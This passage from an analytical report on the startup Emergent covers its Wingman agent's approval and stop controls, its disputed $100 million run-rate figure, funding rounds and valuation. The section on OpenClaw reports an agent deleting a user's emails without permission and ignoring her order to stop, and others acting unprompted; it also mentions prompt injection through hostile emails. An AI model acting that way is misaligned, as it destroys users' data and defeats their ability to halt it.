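Users can also limit the damage by connecting fewer services. If the owner of a small agency connects a calendar but not the customer database, neither a mistake nor a prompt injection can make Wingman read the database. But Wingman also can't look up a client before a call.

An automatic reviewer is another option. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that testers saw. The testers caught only six that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have blocked just under 90%. In October 2026, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps, though in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The study tested coding commands, and an automatic reviewer may be worse at spotting a wrong price in an email.

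Better approval requests would help users who still review the agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether the user can recover from an action, with stronger warnings when recovery is difficult. Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, which would go ahead unless the user cancelled. Yan also proposes narrower rules, such as letting the agent reply freely to one regular client but requiring confirmation for new recipients. Wingman could fit both into a chat fairly easily.

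Emergent's decision to have Wingman ask only about consequential actions is therefore reasonable. If it asked about every calendar search, users would soon approve everything. But asking less often makes users' protection depend more on how Wingman decides which actions are consequential, which is the part of the system Emergent has explained least.

### What OpenClaw's problems mean for a hosted agent

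In OpenClaw's best-known mishap, an approval rule failed completely. Yue, an AI safety director at Meta, had told the agent not to act without permission, but it started deleting messages. It continued when Yue told it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer and shut the program down. According to Entrepreneur's *Why Executives Are Suddenly Very Nervous About Autonomous AI*, the volume of email seems to have exceeded the agent's memory limit, and the agent lost track of the earlier conversation.

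Yue's rule was only a sentence in the conversation, so it could drop out of the text the model received. Wingman also has to leave out some text when a conversation gets long. If separate software enforced the rule, it would still hold back the deletion after the sentence dropped out. Straiker reports that Wingman now has such software, which must clear each action the model proposes. If it works as described, it is Emergent's best protection against a repeat of the Yue incident.

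Other concerns about OpenClaw come from its broad access. UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* explains that the agent runs on the user's side and connects messaging apps and tools to an outside language model. It also recounts stories of agents acting unprompted, including one that contested an insurance denial and one that set up a dating profile for its owner. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* relays warnings that the agent can expose sensitive information, and advises users to give it minimum permissions and supervise it closely. In February, Goldman (2026) reported an expert's view that average users might want to avoid it for now.

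A hosted service removes some of this risk. Wingman runs on Emergent's servers, so a mistake is less likely to reach private files on the user's computer. It also runs code in sandboxes, which adds some protection. Emergent's engineers install security updates, whereas OpenClaw users have to install their own, which a florist or a roofer could easily neglect.

Hosting does little to reduce the risks of inbox access. Wingman can misinterpret a request or read a hostile email, just as OpenClaw can. Emergent also needs continuing access to many customers' accounts, so a break-in at the company could affect all of them at once, while a break-in on one OpenClaw user's computer mainly affects that person.

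Yue could end the program by hand, but a Wingman user can't, because the agent runs on Emergent's servers. The one-tap stop control described on the product page is therefore an important safeguard, if it cuts the agent off directly instead of just sending the model another message. If the control fails, a user can usually withdraw an app's access in their Google or Microsoft account settings.

### Security certification and incident record

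Emergent's website displays a SOC 2 Type I mark. For a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor examines how a company protects the systems and data it handles for customers. A Type I report covers whether the company's controls, such as limits on which employees can see customer data, are suitably designed on a specific date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months.

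A SOC 2 report can be narrow in scope. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) from METR, which evaluates AI models, covers the security controls of a single platform as of 1 August 2025. SAP (2025) warns that the examination for one of its own reports excludes its subcontractors' controls. If Emergent's auditor took the same approach, the report would not cover the companies that supply Emergent's computing and language models. The mark does not give the date or the products covered, so the report may not cover Wingman.

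Even a report that covered Wingman would not settle the questions about approvals, because an auditor can find that Emergent restricts its employees' access properly while the agent still sends a client the wrong price. The mark is a reasonable minimum for a company that holds other people's email. A business with confidential clients should ask for the full report and find out whether a Type II report exists.

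Besides the mark, Emergent has published a companion post describing how it built Wingman's defences, according to Straiker. Hiring outside attackers before launch was a good decision.

The press does not seem to have reported a security incident involving Wingman, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. Yue's lost emails became news partly because of Yue's job. A florist whose agent sent the wrong invoice would probably just apologise to the customer, and someone whose agent leaked data through a prompt injection might never find out.

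## What does the $100 million revenue figure measure?

The $100 million is one month of Emergent's revenue, about $8.3 million in early 2026, multiplied by twelve. Emergent had not earned $100 million when it announced the figure, and its customers had not signed contracts to pay that much. The announcement led to an argument because Emergent used the abbreviation "ARR", which many investors associate with steadier income.

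### Two meanings of ARR

ARR originally stood for annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions or contracts that a company expects its customers to renew. For a company that bills by the month:

Annual recurring revenue = combined monthly price of all active subscriptions × 12

Some companies now use the same letters for an annualised run rate, the kind of figure Emergent reported in February. Based on a single month, the formula is:

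Annualised run rate = all revenue from the latest month × 12

The two formulas give the same answer for a company that sells only monthly subscriptions, but they differ when customers also buy extras. Suppose a company has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month, so its annual recurring revenue is $240,000. If those subscribers also buy $30,000 of extra credits in March, the annualised run rate for March is $600,000. If nobody buys extras in April, the run rate drops back to $240,000, while annual recurring revenue stays the same in both months.

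Garfinkle (2025), in *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty 'ARR'*, explains that investors came to trust annual recurring revenue (ARR) because software companies usually charged a yearly price per user and few customers left. The companies also kept signed contracts that had not started in a separate total. AI startups have been much looser about what they count. Six venture capitalists told Garfinkle that founders were including trial projects, one-off deals and contracts not yet in use. One founder's claim of $325,000 involved a two-week trial, and the founder had it "on good authority" that the customer would extend it.

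Emergent's figure is sounder than that, because its customers had already paid. The open question is how many of them would pay again.

### What customers pay for

Emergent combines subscriptions with usage-based pricing, which means charging by how much a customer uses. No Code MBA's *Emergent Pricing 2026* (2026), a guide updated on 12 November, lists these prices for the app builder:

| Plan | Price, billed monthly | Price per month, billed annually | Credits included | Price per credit, billed monthly |
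|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | | 10 on the first day | |
| Standard | $20 | $17 | 100 a month | $0.20 |
| Pro | $200 | $167 | 750 a month | about $0.27 |

Large companies negotiate their own prices. Credits cost more on the Pro plan than on Standard, but the Pro price also covers extra features, such as a model that can take in much more text at once.

Emergent's *Credits and Pricing* (2025) lists planning, writing code, testing and putting apps online as agent work that uses credits, and harder jobs use more. Customers who run out can buy extra credits, which Emergent calls top-ups. According to Emergent's *The Beginner's Guide*, unused subscription credits expire at the end of each billing cycle, but top-ups never expire.

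Customers also use credits to keep an app online. An undated Emergent help page lists hosting at 50 credits a month for each published app, though the charge may have changed. At that rate, the clinic owner from the earlier example would use half of a Standard plan's credits to keep the booking page online, leaving the other half for all corrections and new features.

Some of these charges are more likely to recur than others. A Standard subscriber probably keeps paying while the app is useful, though someone on monthly billing can cancel at any time. Hosting charges continue for as long as the app is online. Top-ups are much less predictable, because building an app takes a burst of work. The clinic owner might buy several hundred extra credits in the first month and almost none in the sixth, and still be a satisfied customer.

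Dissatisfied customers can also spend a lot in a short time. Reviewers found that bug fixes and repeated changes use up credits quickly, so some of Emergent's revenue comes from customers paying to correct the agents' mistakes. An annualised run rate combines this spending with that of satisfied customers, and is accurate only if later months bring in as much.

### From one month to a year

Multiplying monthly revenue of $8.3 million by 12 gives $99.6 million. Emergent would make that much over the following year only if its monthly revenue averaged at least $8.3 million.

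Suppose Emergent gained no new customers and its existing customers spent 10% less each month. This is a hypothetical rate, since Emergent has not published the real one. Revenue would be $8.3 million in the first month, $7.5 million in the second and $6.7 million in the third. By the twelfth month it would be $2.6 million. The total for the year would be:

$8.3 million × (1 − 0.9¹²) ÷ 0.1 ≈ $60 million

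The same first month can lead to very different years:

| Change each month | Revenue over twelve months |
|---|---|
| 10% fall | $60 million |
| 5% fall | $76 million |
| No change | $100 million |
| 5% rise | $132 million |
| 10% rise | $177 million |

An annualised run rate understates what a fast-growing company will earn over the next year, and Emergent had been growing very quickly. In September 2025, three months after the commercial launch, Jha announced "$15M ARR" in a post that eChai Ventures' *In Focus Today* reprinted. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, puts the figure at $25 million in December. Y Combinator gives $50 million after seven months, which would be around January 2026. In its February release, Emergent reported that the figure had doubled from $50 million to $100 million in one month.

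| Date | Annualised run rate | Revenue that month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $15 million | $1.3 million | eChai Ventures |
| December 2025 | $25 million | $2.1 million | Sacra |
| January 2026 | $50 million | $4.2 million | Y Combinator |
| February 2026 | $100 million | $8.3 million | Emergent |
| July 2026 | $120 million | $10 million | The Next Web |

The monthly amounts are the run rates divided by twelve. Filling in the missing months with plausible values gives a rough estimate of $20 million in total revenue from the launch to the February announcement, far below $100 million. Such a gap is normal for a company that has just grown very fast. Infinity Compliance, which reposted an Economic Times article on the dispute, gives the example of Anthropic, whose run rate was $19 billion at the end of February, when its revenue to date had just passed $5 billion.

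A company can reasonably base its run rate on either a month or a quarter, but the choice also matters a great deal when revenue doubles in a month. Emergent's $100 million figure is based on its best month up to that point. Its revenue for December, January and February comes to about $14.6 million, and multiplying that by four gives a run rate of about $58 million.

### The dispute over the February announcement

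Emergent headlined its 17 February release "Emergent Reaches $100M ARR in 8 Months". The first paragraph defined ARR as "annual run rate", so Emergent did not claim that the revenue was recurring. But anyone who read only the headline could easily have assumed the older meaning, annual recurring revenue. Sacra, a company that analyses such figures, still describes the $100 million that way. AWS used the clearer phrase "annualized revenue".

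The criticism grew in March. On the 28th, the Indian business publication The Morning Context published *Emergent’s ARR is all smoke and mirrors* (2026), which argued that the claim "does not quite add up". Other critics called it "vibe accounting", according to Outlook Business' *The $100 Million Question*.

Jha told Moneycontrol, an Indian financial news site, that Emergent had made roughly $8.3 million to $8.4 million in a month and that this was "money that has hit our bank". He also acknowledged that it was not contracted annual revenue.

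That reply addresses only one possible objection. Evidence of payments would refute a claim that Emergent had invented its sales. But the more serious complaint was that the figure made the sales look more dependable than they were, and payments received in February don't show whether customers will still be paying in August.

Most of Emergent's prominent defenders had a financial interest in it. Vinod Khosla's firm, Khosla Ventures, was one of the two main investors in the January round. He argued that companies now measure ARR in many ways but that nobody can dispute cash collections. His argument is close to Jha's answer and has the same weakness.

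Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed India, argued that the number of tokens customers use matters most. Lightspeed is also an Emergent investor. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process, and customers who use more of them have to buy more credits. Token use shows that people are working with the product, but it can also rise because an agent keeps failing to fix a bug. Emergent also has to pay for the tokens.

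Emergent published the $100 million figure in a press release, so readers could reasonably ask what it meant. Girish Mathrubootham, who co-founded the software company Freshworks, thought outsiders should let founders work and not scrutinize every figure from a private company. He also co-founded Together Fund, an early investor in Emergent. His advice would be more persuasive if journalists had obtained the figure from a leak.

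Manav Garg, the other Together Fund founder in the debate, praised Emergent's growth but asked what the real number was, despite his stake in the company. He told the Economic Times that a run rate is "useful directionally" but does not replace actual revenue, and that "run rate" is the better label because Emergent sells a mix of subscriptions and credits. Garg may have since joined Emergent's board. Whalesbook's *Emergent Eyes $1.5B Valuation as Manav Garg Joins Board* reports this in its headline, but the article is not a strong source because it describes Emergent as focused on large enterprise clients, who bring in very little of its revenue.

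Gopal Jain runs Gaja Capital, which is not among the investors Emergent has named. Speaking about AI startups in general, he told Outlook Business that investors should look at gross margins, retention and customer concentration. He considered usage-based pricing a good fit for AI products, but objected that investors cannot compare companies that use the same abbreviation for contracted, annualised and run-rate revenue.

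Garg and Jain have the stronger argument. Emergent's arithmetic was right and its release contained the correct term, but the headline encouraged readers to compare Emergent with companies whose customers had committed to pay for a year. "Emergent made $8.3 million last month" would have avoided that confusion and been just as impressive to anyone who knew how new the product was.

Several investors and founders told the Economic Times that reporting the larger number helps startups raise money. One venture capitalist compared the practice to the way online shops used to advertise the total value of goods sold through their sites. Eternal, the Indian company that owns the delivery services Zomato and Blinkit, started subtracting discounts from its headline figure last year.

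### Payments and revenue

Jha's phrase about money in the bank also leaves an accounting question open, because a payment is not the same as revenue. A company normally counts revenue when it provides the service. Bradley Bennett, chair of the accounting department at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, makes this point in Garfinkle's article.

The difference could matter for annual plans. The Standard plan, billed annually, costs $17 a month, or $204 for the year, which companies usually collect upfront. Proper accounts would show $17 of revenue in the first month. If Emergent instead counted the whole $204 and multiplied it by twelve, one customer would add $2,448 to the run rate.

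Top-up credits raise a similar problem because they never expire. A customer can buy credits in February and use them in June, so Emergent receives the money months before it provides most of the service.

It is unclear how Emergent handles either case. In its statement to the Economic Times, the company referred to "monthly realised revenue", which may mean it spreads annual payments over the year. Emergent could clear this up by publishing how much of the $8.3 million came from annual plans and unused credits. If few customers pay annually and most use their credits quickly, the effect will be small.

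### How much the typical customer pays

Sacra reports that Emergent had about 150,000 paying customers in February, or 2.5% of its six million users. Dividing $100 million by 150,000 gives about $667 a year per customer, or $56 a month. Sacra's profile isn't reliable in every detail, since it gives Emergent's founding year as 1998, but a customer count of this size fits what the company reported later.

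Most customers probably pay very little and a few pay a lot, which would explain an average of $56 a month for a product with plans at $20 and $200. Emergent's statement to the Economic Times supports this. The company said 65–70% of its monthly revenue came from "power users", whom it described as small businesses and new businesses "spending more than $300".

Emergent did not specify a period for the $300. A month seems most likely, because a Standard subscriber already spends $240 a year and it would be strange to call someone who spends slightly more a power user. On that assumption, the figures work out as follows:

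- 70% of $8.3 million is $5.8 million a month. If each power user spends at least $300, there can be at most about 19,000 of them.
- The remaining 30–35% of revenue is between $2.5 million and $2.9 million a month.
- At least 130,000 other customers share that remainder, so they pay an average of about $22 or less.

The result fits the price list well, because $22 is close to the price of a Standard plan. It also means no more than about 13% of paying customers brought in around two-thirds of the revenue. If Emergent meant $300 over a customer's whole time on the platform, there could be many more power users and the revenue would be less concentrated.

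Under the monthly reading, at least a fifth of Emergent's total revenue would come from purchases beyond a subscription. The most expensive standard plan costs $200, so a customer who spends $300 a month must spend at least $100, or a third of the total, on something else, presumably top-ups. The share is higher for anyone who spends more or has a cheaper plan, and power users bring in at least 65% of revenue.

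Subscriptions alone could therefore account for at most about $78 million of the $100 million, and probably much less. The estimate assumes that each power user has one plan and pays monthly at the current price, and it leaves out companies with custom contracts. Some of the extra credits may also pay for hosting, which is a recurring expense. Still, on these assumptions, Emergent could not have reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue by the older definition.

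Jain's concern about customer concentration was that a few large contracts can support an otherwise weak business. Emergent doesn't seem to have that problem. AskFuzz, which summarises reports by the Indian outlets Inc42 and Mint, says large companies provided less than 5% of revenue in July. Outlook Business reports that small and medium businesses contributed about 70%, with revenue split evenly between North America, Europe and the rest of the world. Losing any one customer would therefore have little effect on revenue, but if up to 19,000 heavy users provide most of it, a change that affects many of them at once, such as a cheaper competing product, would have a large effect.

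### Slower growth by July

In July 2026, when Emergent announced its next funding round, Jha said the company had an annualised run rate of $120 million and 200,000 paying customers. These seem to be the most recent figures the company has given. Neither The Next Web nor AskFuzz separates Wingman's revenue from the app builder's, so the agent's earnings can't be worked out from the total.

The figure rose from $100 million to $120 million in five months, an average of about 3.7% a month. That is healthy growth for most businesses, but much slower than in the month before Emergent's February announcement, when the figure doubled. A forecast that extended the earlier growth into the summer would have been far too high.

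Emergent's run rate may have stayed near $100 million for two months or so before rising again. AskFuzz relays that the July run rate was up about 20% on the previous quarter, which implies that it was still around $100 million in April. The Economic Times article, published after 10 March, also describes $8.3 million as Emergent's current monthly revenue. However, the company may just have been repeating its February figure, and the 20% is rounded.

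AskFuzz also mentions growth of 15–20% a month, probably in users, since the sentence is about monthly active users. The figure can't describe revenue growth since February, because even 15% a month would have taken the run rate to about $200 million by July.

According to the same summary, revenue and paying users had both grown fourfold since the previous funding round. Dividing the July figures by four gives a starting run rate of about $30 million and 50,000 paying customers. Emergent announced the round in January, when Y Combinator's figure was already about $50 million, so the comparison probably starts in late 2025. If so, more than three-quarters of the increase in the run rate had happened by February. "Fourfold" is accurate on that basis, but it doesn't show that growth slowed after February.

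Between February and July, paying customers increased by a third and revenue by a fifth, so the average payment fell from about $667 a year to $600. These figures are rounded, so the drop may be smaller than it appears. New customers may be starting on the cheapest plan, or the heavy spenders of early 2026 may have finished their apps and cut back.

According to AskFuzz, Emergent expects a run rate of roughly $500 million within 12 to 15 months of the July announcement. That would require growth of 10–13% every month. Monthly growth was only about 6% even in the quarter to July, when it seems to have picked up.

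### Retention and margins

The table of possible years above shows why retention matters so much. Retention is the share of customers, or of their spending, that remains after a given time. Jain prefers to measure spending, using what investors call net revenue retention:

Net revenue retention = what last year's customers spend now ÷ what the same customers spent then

Net revenue retention leaves out new customers, so a company can't improve it with advertising. But it can stay high even when many customers leave. Suppose 100 people each pay Emergent $20 in their first month. Three months later, 90 have left and the other ten are spending $200 each. The group still brings in $2,000, so net revenue retention over those three months is 100%.

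Emergent told the Economic Times that its power users have "high retention rates" and that their spending more than doubles within a couple of months. These favourable results leave out everyone who tried the product for a month and left, because customers count as power users only if they stay for a while and spend heavily.

Investors who want a fairer measure track customers who started paying in the same month. Ashish Kumar of the investment firm Fundamentum checks how many remain after one, three, six and twelve months, according to Outlook Business' *Revenue, Retention and Supernova Growth*. In the same article, Anil Joshi of Unicorn Ventures considers 30–50% retention healthy for AI startups that sell to consumers and 20% good for those that sell to businesses. Joshi doesn't specify a period, so these are loose benchmarks.

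They do suggest that the hypothetical 10% monthly fall is plausible. After a year at that rate, a group of customers would be spending 28% of what it spent at the start. If Emergent's customers behave like that, the company has to replace nearly three-quarters of their spending each year before it can grow.

Pranav Pai of the venture firm 3one4 Capital prefers to judge AI startups by contracted revenue. This test is stricter, but it would undervalue a business like Emergent, whose customers are mostly small firms that buy credits with a card. A small firm that has paid every month for a year is probably a better customer than a large company about to cancel its contract. Twelve months of customer retention figures would be more useful for judging Emergent than contracts.

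Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service:

Gross margin = (revenue − direct costs) ÷ revenue

Traditional software companies can serve an extra customer for very little. Emergent has to pay for computing and AI models whenever a customer's agents do work, so its costs rise with its sales. Emergent doesn't appear to have published those costs, but if running the agents cost a hypothetical $12 of a customer's $20 subscription, the gross margin would be 40%. A $100 million run rate would then leave $40 million a year for salaries, marketing and everything else.

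Jha told the Economic Times that gross margins were improving and that it was costing less to win each customer. That is encouraging but hard to interpret without a number, since a margin can improve from 10% to 20% and still be poor for a software company. Gross margin also depends on how Emergent accounts for free users, who made up more than 97% of all users in February. Emergent has to pay for the credits it gives each new free user, and its gross margin would be higher if it recorded them as a marketing expense rather than a direct cost.

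## What did investors pay for Emergent, and on what evidence?

In July 2026, investors put $130 million into Emergent at a valuation of $1.5 billion, five times the January valuation. The company's annualised run rate had grown only 2.4 times, from $50 million to $120 million, so investors paid about twice as much for each dollar of run rate as in January.

### The funding rounds

Startups usually sell shares in rounds, starting with a seed round, then Series A, B and C. One or more lead investors negotiate the price.

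| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation after the round | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Unclear | $7 million | Unclear | Unclear | $7 million |
| Series A | September 2025 | $23 million | Lightspeed | $100 million | $30 million |
| Series B | January 2026 | $70 million | Khosla Ventures and SoftBank Vision Fund 2 | $300 million | $100 million |
| Series C | July 2026 | $130 million | Creaegis, with MNI Ventures–Claypond Capital and Sentinel Global as co-leads | $1.5 billion | $230 million |

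The amounts invested come from Emergent's press releases, but the first two valuations come from news coverage. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Emergent Raises $70 Million for AI Coding Platform* gives both valuations. According to Reuters' *Indian AI startup Emergent raises $70m in round led by Softbank*, the company did not disclose its valuation in January. It indirectly confirmed the January figure in July, when it announced that its valuation had grown fivefold to $1.5 billion (Emergent, 2026).

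Google's AI Futures Fund, which gives startups money and early access to Google's models, also invested between the Series A and the Series B. The amount is unclear, but the four rounds in the table add up to the $230 million that Emergent says it has raised in total, so Google's investment was either very small or part of one of those rounds.

The three firms that led the Series C are not among the investors Emergent named in its earlier rounds. A price that new investors agree to pay is better evidence of a company's value than one set by existing shareholders, who benefit when their own shares rise in value. Creaegis is a private equity firm. Venture Intelligence's *AI coding startup Emergent raises $130-M from Creaegis, Sentinel Global, Manipal Group* identifies MNI Ventures and Claypond as investment firms of the Manipal Group, an Indian conglomerate.

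### What the valuations mean

The valuations in the table are post-money, which means they include the new money. Anyone can therefore work out how much of the company a round's investors bought:

Share bought = money invested ÷ post-money valuation

Investors paid $70 million for about 23% of Emergent in the January Series B, which valued it at $300 million, and $130 million for about 9% in the July Series C, which valued it at $1.5 billion. Existing shareholders took part in both rounds, so new investors got less than those percentages.

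The fivefold increase slightly overstates what the January investors gained. Excluding the new $130 million, Emergent's July valuation was $1.37 billion, about 4.6 times the $300 million valuation in January. If the company issued no other shares between the two rounds, the $70 million invested in January had become about $320 million on paper.

A startup's valuation applies the price of its newest shares to all its shares. The newest shares often carry extra rights, such as letting investors get their money back first if somebody buys the company, so the shares might not actually sell for $320 million. Emergent has not published the terms of its newest shares.

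### SoftBank's role

Emergent is "SoftBank-backed" because SoftBank Vision Fund 2, one of the Japanese group's technology funds, co-led the January round with Khosla Ventures and invested again in July. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises SoftBank Group on Emergent’s US$70 Million Series B* (2026), a notice from SoftBank's lawyers, confirms the joint lead. SoftBank did not lead the July round, and the size of its stake is unclear.

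The investment was small by SoftBank's standards. *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO* (Clavel, 2026) names Emergent as one of four new investments in a financial year when the funds invested more than $37 billion. The whole Series B, including the other investors' money, comes to less than 0.2% of that. SoftBank's participation shows that a large investor examined Emergent and liked it, but not that it risked much of its money.

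In Emergent's January release, Sarthak Misra, a partner at SoftBank's investment arm, explained its decision to invest by saying that Emergent was removing the technical and financial barriers that had limited who could build software. Vinod Khosla said the company was growing at "a pace we rarely see" and serving people whom the makers of earlier software tools had ignored. In July, Prakash Parthasarathy of Creaegis argued that small businesses could use automation to overcome their old disadvantages.

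These statements are for a press release, so they focus on the opportunity. Only Khosla's refers to something measurable, the speed of growth, and none of the three mentions retention or margins. The investors may have studied both privately.

The deal was also a return to India for SoftBank. Upadhyay, in *SoftBank recalibrates India strategy amid exits and renewed AI focus*, reports that SoftBank funded 14 Indian startups in 2021 and five in 2022, was largely inactive for the next two years, and made no new investments there in 2025, though it did put more money into Juspay, which it already partly owned. Sumer Juneja, who heads SoftBank's investing in India, acknowledged the slowdown in an interview with Verma and Shah (2025), *If you have a deal, we have the money, says SoftBank*, and attributed it to the normal cycle of investing and selling. By then SoftBank was looking at Indian AI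 startups.

Upadhyay saw the planned deals as a sign that SoftBank preferred platforms that serve large companies and have predictable revenue. Emergent doesn't fit that description well because it sells mainly to small businesses and partly through credits. It better fits another change Upadhyay describes, SoftBank's new willingness to start with smaller investments in AI companies.

### Price compared with revenue

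Investors often compare startups by their revenue multiple, which is the valuation divided by the run rate. Emergent's multiple depends heavily on which month's run rate goes with which valuation.

| Date | Valuation | Annualised run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $100 million | $15 million | 6.7 |
| January 2026 | $300 million | $50 million | 6 |
| April 2026 (talks) | $1.5 billion | about $100 million | about 15 |
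| July 2026 | $1.5 billion | $120 million | 12.5 |

Measured on the announcement dates, the multiple doubled between January and July, but investors normally agree on a price weeks or months earlier. If SoftBank and Khosla settled on $300 million in December, when the run rate was only about $25 million, they paid 12 times the run rate. The press was already reporting the $1.5 billion price in April, when it was about 15 times the run rate. Measured on those earlier dates, the multiple rose by a quarter.

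The timing probably also explains the high price. In January, Emergent expected to reach a run rate of $100 million by April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Emergent triples valuation in $70M funding round* (2026). It reached that rate in February, so investors who began talks in March or early April saw a company that had just doubled its run rate in a month and beaten its own forecast. Growth then slowed sharply, but the price stayed at $1.5 billion.

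A higher multiple makes sense if investors expect revenue to grow faster, last longer or cost less to earn. Growth since February does not support a higher multiple. If Emergent reaches the $500 million run rate it forecast for the second half of 2027, the July investors will have paid only three times that figure, but reaching it would take much faster growth.

Strong customer retention and margins would justify a higher price even with slower growth, but Emergent has not published figures for either. By April, it had about ten months of payment records, up from seven in January, so investors could see whether customers from summer 2025 were still paying.

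Wingman is a weak explanation for the increase. Moneycontrol reported the $1.5 billion price six days before Emergent launched the agent. Investors may have seen it in advance and liked it, but Emergent's July funding release does not mention Wingman.

Investors were also competing to fund AI companies. Clavel cites an estimate from the data firm Crunchbase that AI companies raised $211 billion in 2025, 85% more than the year before and over half of all venture capital. When investors put that much money into similar companies, a startup's price can rise without any change in the startup itself.

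### Similar companies

The Next Web finds Emergent's valuation modest compared with those of two better-known AI coding companies. Lovable was reportedly seeking a valuation of $13.2 billion in July, almost nine times Emergent's. SpaceX bought Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in June, 40 times Emergent's valuation.

The article gives no revenue for Lovable or Cursor, so their prices do not show that Emergent was cheap. Emergent was valued at 12.5 times its run rate. At that multiple, Lovable would need a run rate of about $1.06 billion to be worth $13.2 billion, and Cursor would need $4.8 billion to be worth $60 billion. If their run rates were lower, their buyers paid more per dollar of revenue than Emergent's investors did.

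Neither price is fully comparable to one set in a funding round. Lovable's was the price the company hoped to get. SpaceX bought control of Cursor, and buyers usually pay extra for control.

### From $250 million to $130 million

*Vibe coding platform Emergent to raise $250 mn, become unicorn* (Paul, 2026) summarised Moneycontrol's first report of the Series C on 9 April. Emergent was in talks to raise $200–250 million from Creaegis and others at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Claw Times, a small site that also relayed the report, wrote that Moneycontrol had three sources and that the parties had not decided whether Creaegis would lead alone or with other new investors.

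By June, the reported amount had fallen slightly. *Emergent nears $200-mn raise at $1.5-bn valuation* (Rajan, 2026) relayed a second Moneycontrol report, which put the round at about $200 million and named Claypond and Amazon as participants. When Emergent announced the round in July, it had raised $130 million, and Amazon was not among the listed investors.

None of the coverage explains the difference. Amazon may have dropped out, although that alone would not necessarily account for $70 million. Moneycontrol's sources may have been too optimistic, or Emergent may have decided to sell fewer shares.

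The unchanged post-money valuation of $1.5 billion is a small point in Emergent's favour. Raising $250 million would have valued the existing business at $1.25 billion and given the round's investors about 17% of the company. Raising $130 million valued the same business at $1.37 billion and gave them 9%. Weak demand would normally push the price down. But founders and investors both like a headline valuation above $1 billion, the level at which the press calls a startup a unicorn, and they may have preferred a smaller round to a lower valuation.

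Investors also paid this price despite the dispute over Emergent's revenue, which The Morning Context had challenged less than two weeks before the talks were first reported. Investors can usually inspect bank records and customer data before they pay, so their decision is some evidence that customers' payments were real, but weaker evidence that those customers will stay.

### Four months or six

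In its July release, Emergent said its valuation had increased fivefold "in just four months". It had announced the Series B on 20 January and the Series C in mid-July, almost six months later. Axios (2026) and Outlook Business both repeated the four-month figure without explaining it, though Outlook Business dated the earlier round to January in the same paragraph. AskFuzz gives six months.

Emergent may be counting the four months to the date when investors agreed on the price, not to the announcement. Four months from 20 January is 20 May, which falls between Moneycontrol's two reports. Emergent could instead be counting from a later completion date for the Series B, but that is less likely because SiliconANGLE reported on 20 January that the round had closed.

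In January, Emergent had also given a shorter interval than Reuters, saying its Series B came "just three months" after its Series A, while Reuters counted four. Six months is the better figure for how long the valuation took to grow, because it is based on dates anyone can check.

### What the public can check

The only company accounts mentioned in coverage of the Series C are too old to help. Venture Intelligence reports that Emergent Labs had operating income of about 3 crore rupees (a little over $300,000) in the 2025 financial year and a profit of about a tenth of that. In India, that year normally ends in March, before the public could buy anything from Emergent. The figures may also cover only the Indian part of the business. The following year's accounts would be far more useful because they would include the surge in early 2026.

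Emergent offered other evidence with the July announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Emergent emerges as the latest AI unicorn after raising $130M in funding* (2026) reports that a car dealer in Germany built a portal for sales, repairs and fleet management for a few hundred dollars, after developers quoted about $20,000. Customers estimated that they saved an average of $83,000 in development costs. The actual quote the German dealer received is more convincing than this estimate, because customers who would never have paid a developer $83,000 did not really save that much.

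Jha also told SiliconANGLE that more than half of customers were using Emergent to build software critical to their daily operations. That would be over 100,000 of its 200,000 paying customers. He separately counted just over 100,000 apps in daily use. The two claims are compatible only if almost every one of those apps belongs to a different paying customer and is critical to that customer's work, or if many customers are still building their apps. Elsewhere the article applies the claim to all users, which cannot be right because Emergent has millions of them.

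### Spending plans and leadership

In January, Jha told Reuters that much of the money would go into products and research on coding agents, with larger teams in San Francisco and Bengaluru. In July, according to The Next Web, Emergent wanted to raise the share of apps that its agents build successfully, support more complex apps, including some that run on open-source models, and perhaps open a European office. Supporting more complex apps will make the success rate harder to raise. The company also told Outlook Business that it would spend more on sales and marketing and double its technical team, mostly in India, within six to eight months, which puts the deadline between January and March 2027.

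It is unclear whether Manav Garg, the investor who reportedly joined Emergent's board, also took a management role, such as executive chairman. His firm, Together Fund, invested in the Series A and Series B, but Emergent did not name it as a participant in the Series C.

The Jha brothers still hold the top management jobs, according to Emergent's 2 November release about the winners of a building contest. Emergent did not mention new funding in the release and does not seem to have announced another round since July.

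## How exposed is Emergent to rivals and to the companies it depends on?

Emergent depends on other companies for both its products. The app builder, which generated the $100 million run rate, relies on Anthropic's Claude models and Amazon's data centres. Wingman can reach its users only through apps that Meta, Telegram and Apple control, and Meta bans general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business service in most countries. Meta and Anthropic also sell their own agents.

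### How an agent connects to a chat app

Telegram is the most welcoming of the three apps to automated programs. It gives them their own kind of account, called a bot, and provides an official interface for running it. A developer registers the bot, and people message it as they would any contact. Telegram has generally let developers do this for free.

WhatsApp has no bot accounts, as Agento's *Connecting WhatsApp* (2026) explains, so agents connect in one of two ways. The official route is the WhatsApp Business Platform, which lets a company's software send and receive messages through a business phone number. On the unofficial route, the user scans a code to link the agent to their own account, as they would link a laptop. Craft's *WhatsApp*, a set-up guide for another agent, warns that the unofficial method uses software that volunteers built by reverse-engineering WhatsApp's web version,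 and that Meta may slow or block the connection.

Wingman probably uses Meta's official platform. Emergent tells new users to just open a chat and start, and a company of its size would be taking a big risk by relying on a connection Meta never approved.

On the official platform, an agent can reply freely for 24 hours after the user's last message. After that, it has to use a template, a message format that Meta approves in advance and charges for. This is awkward for an agent that is supposed to start conversations. If the designer in Bengaluru last wrote to Wingman on Sunday, then on Tuesday Wingman has to raise the client's email with a template, perhaps "You have a request to review", and wait for an answer before explaining the details.

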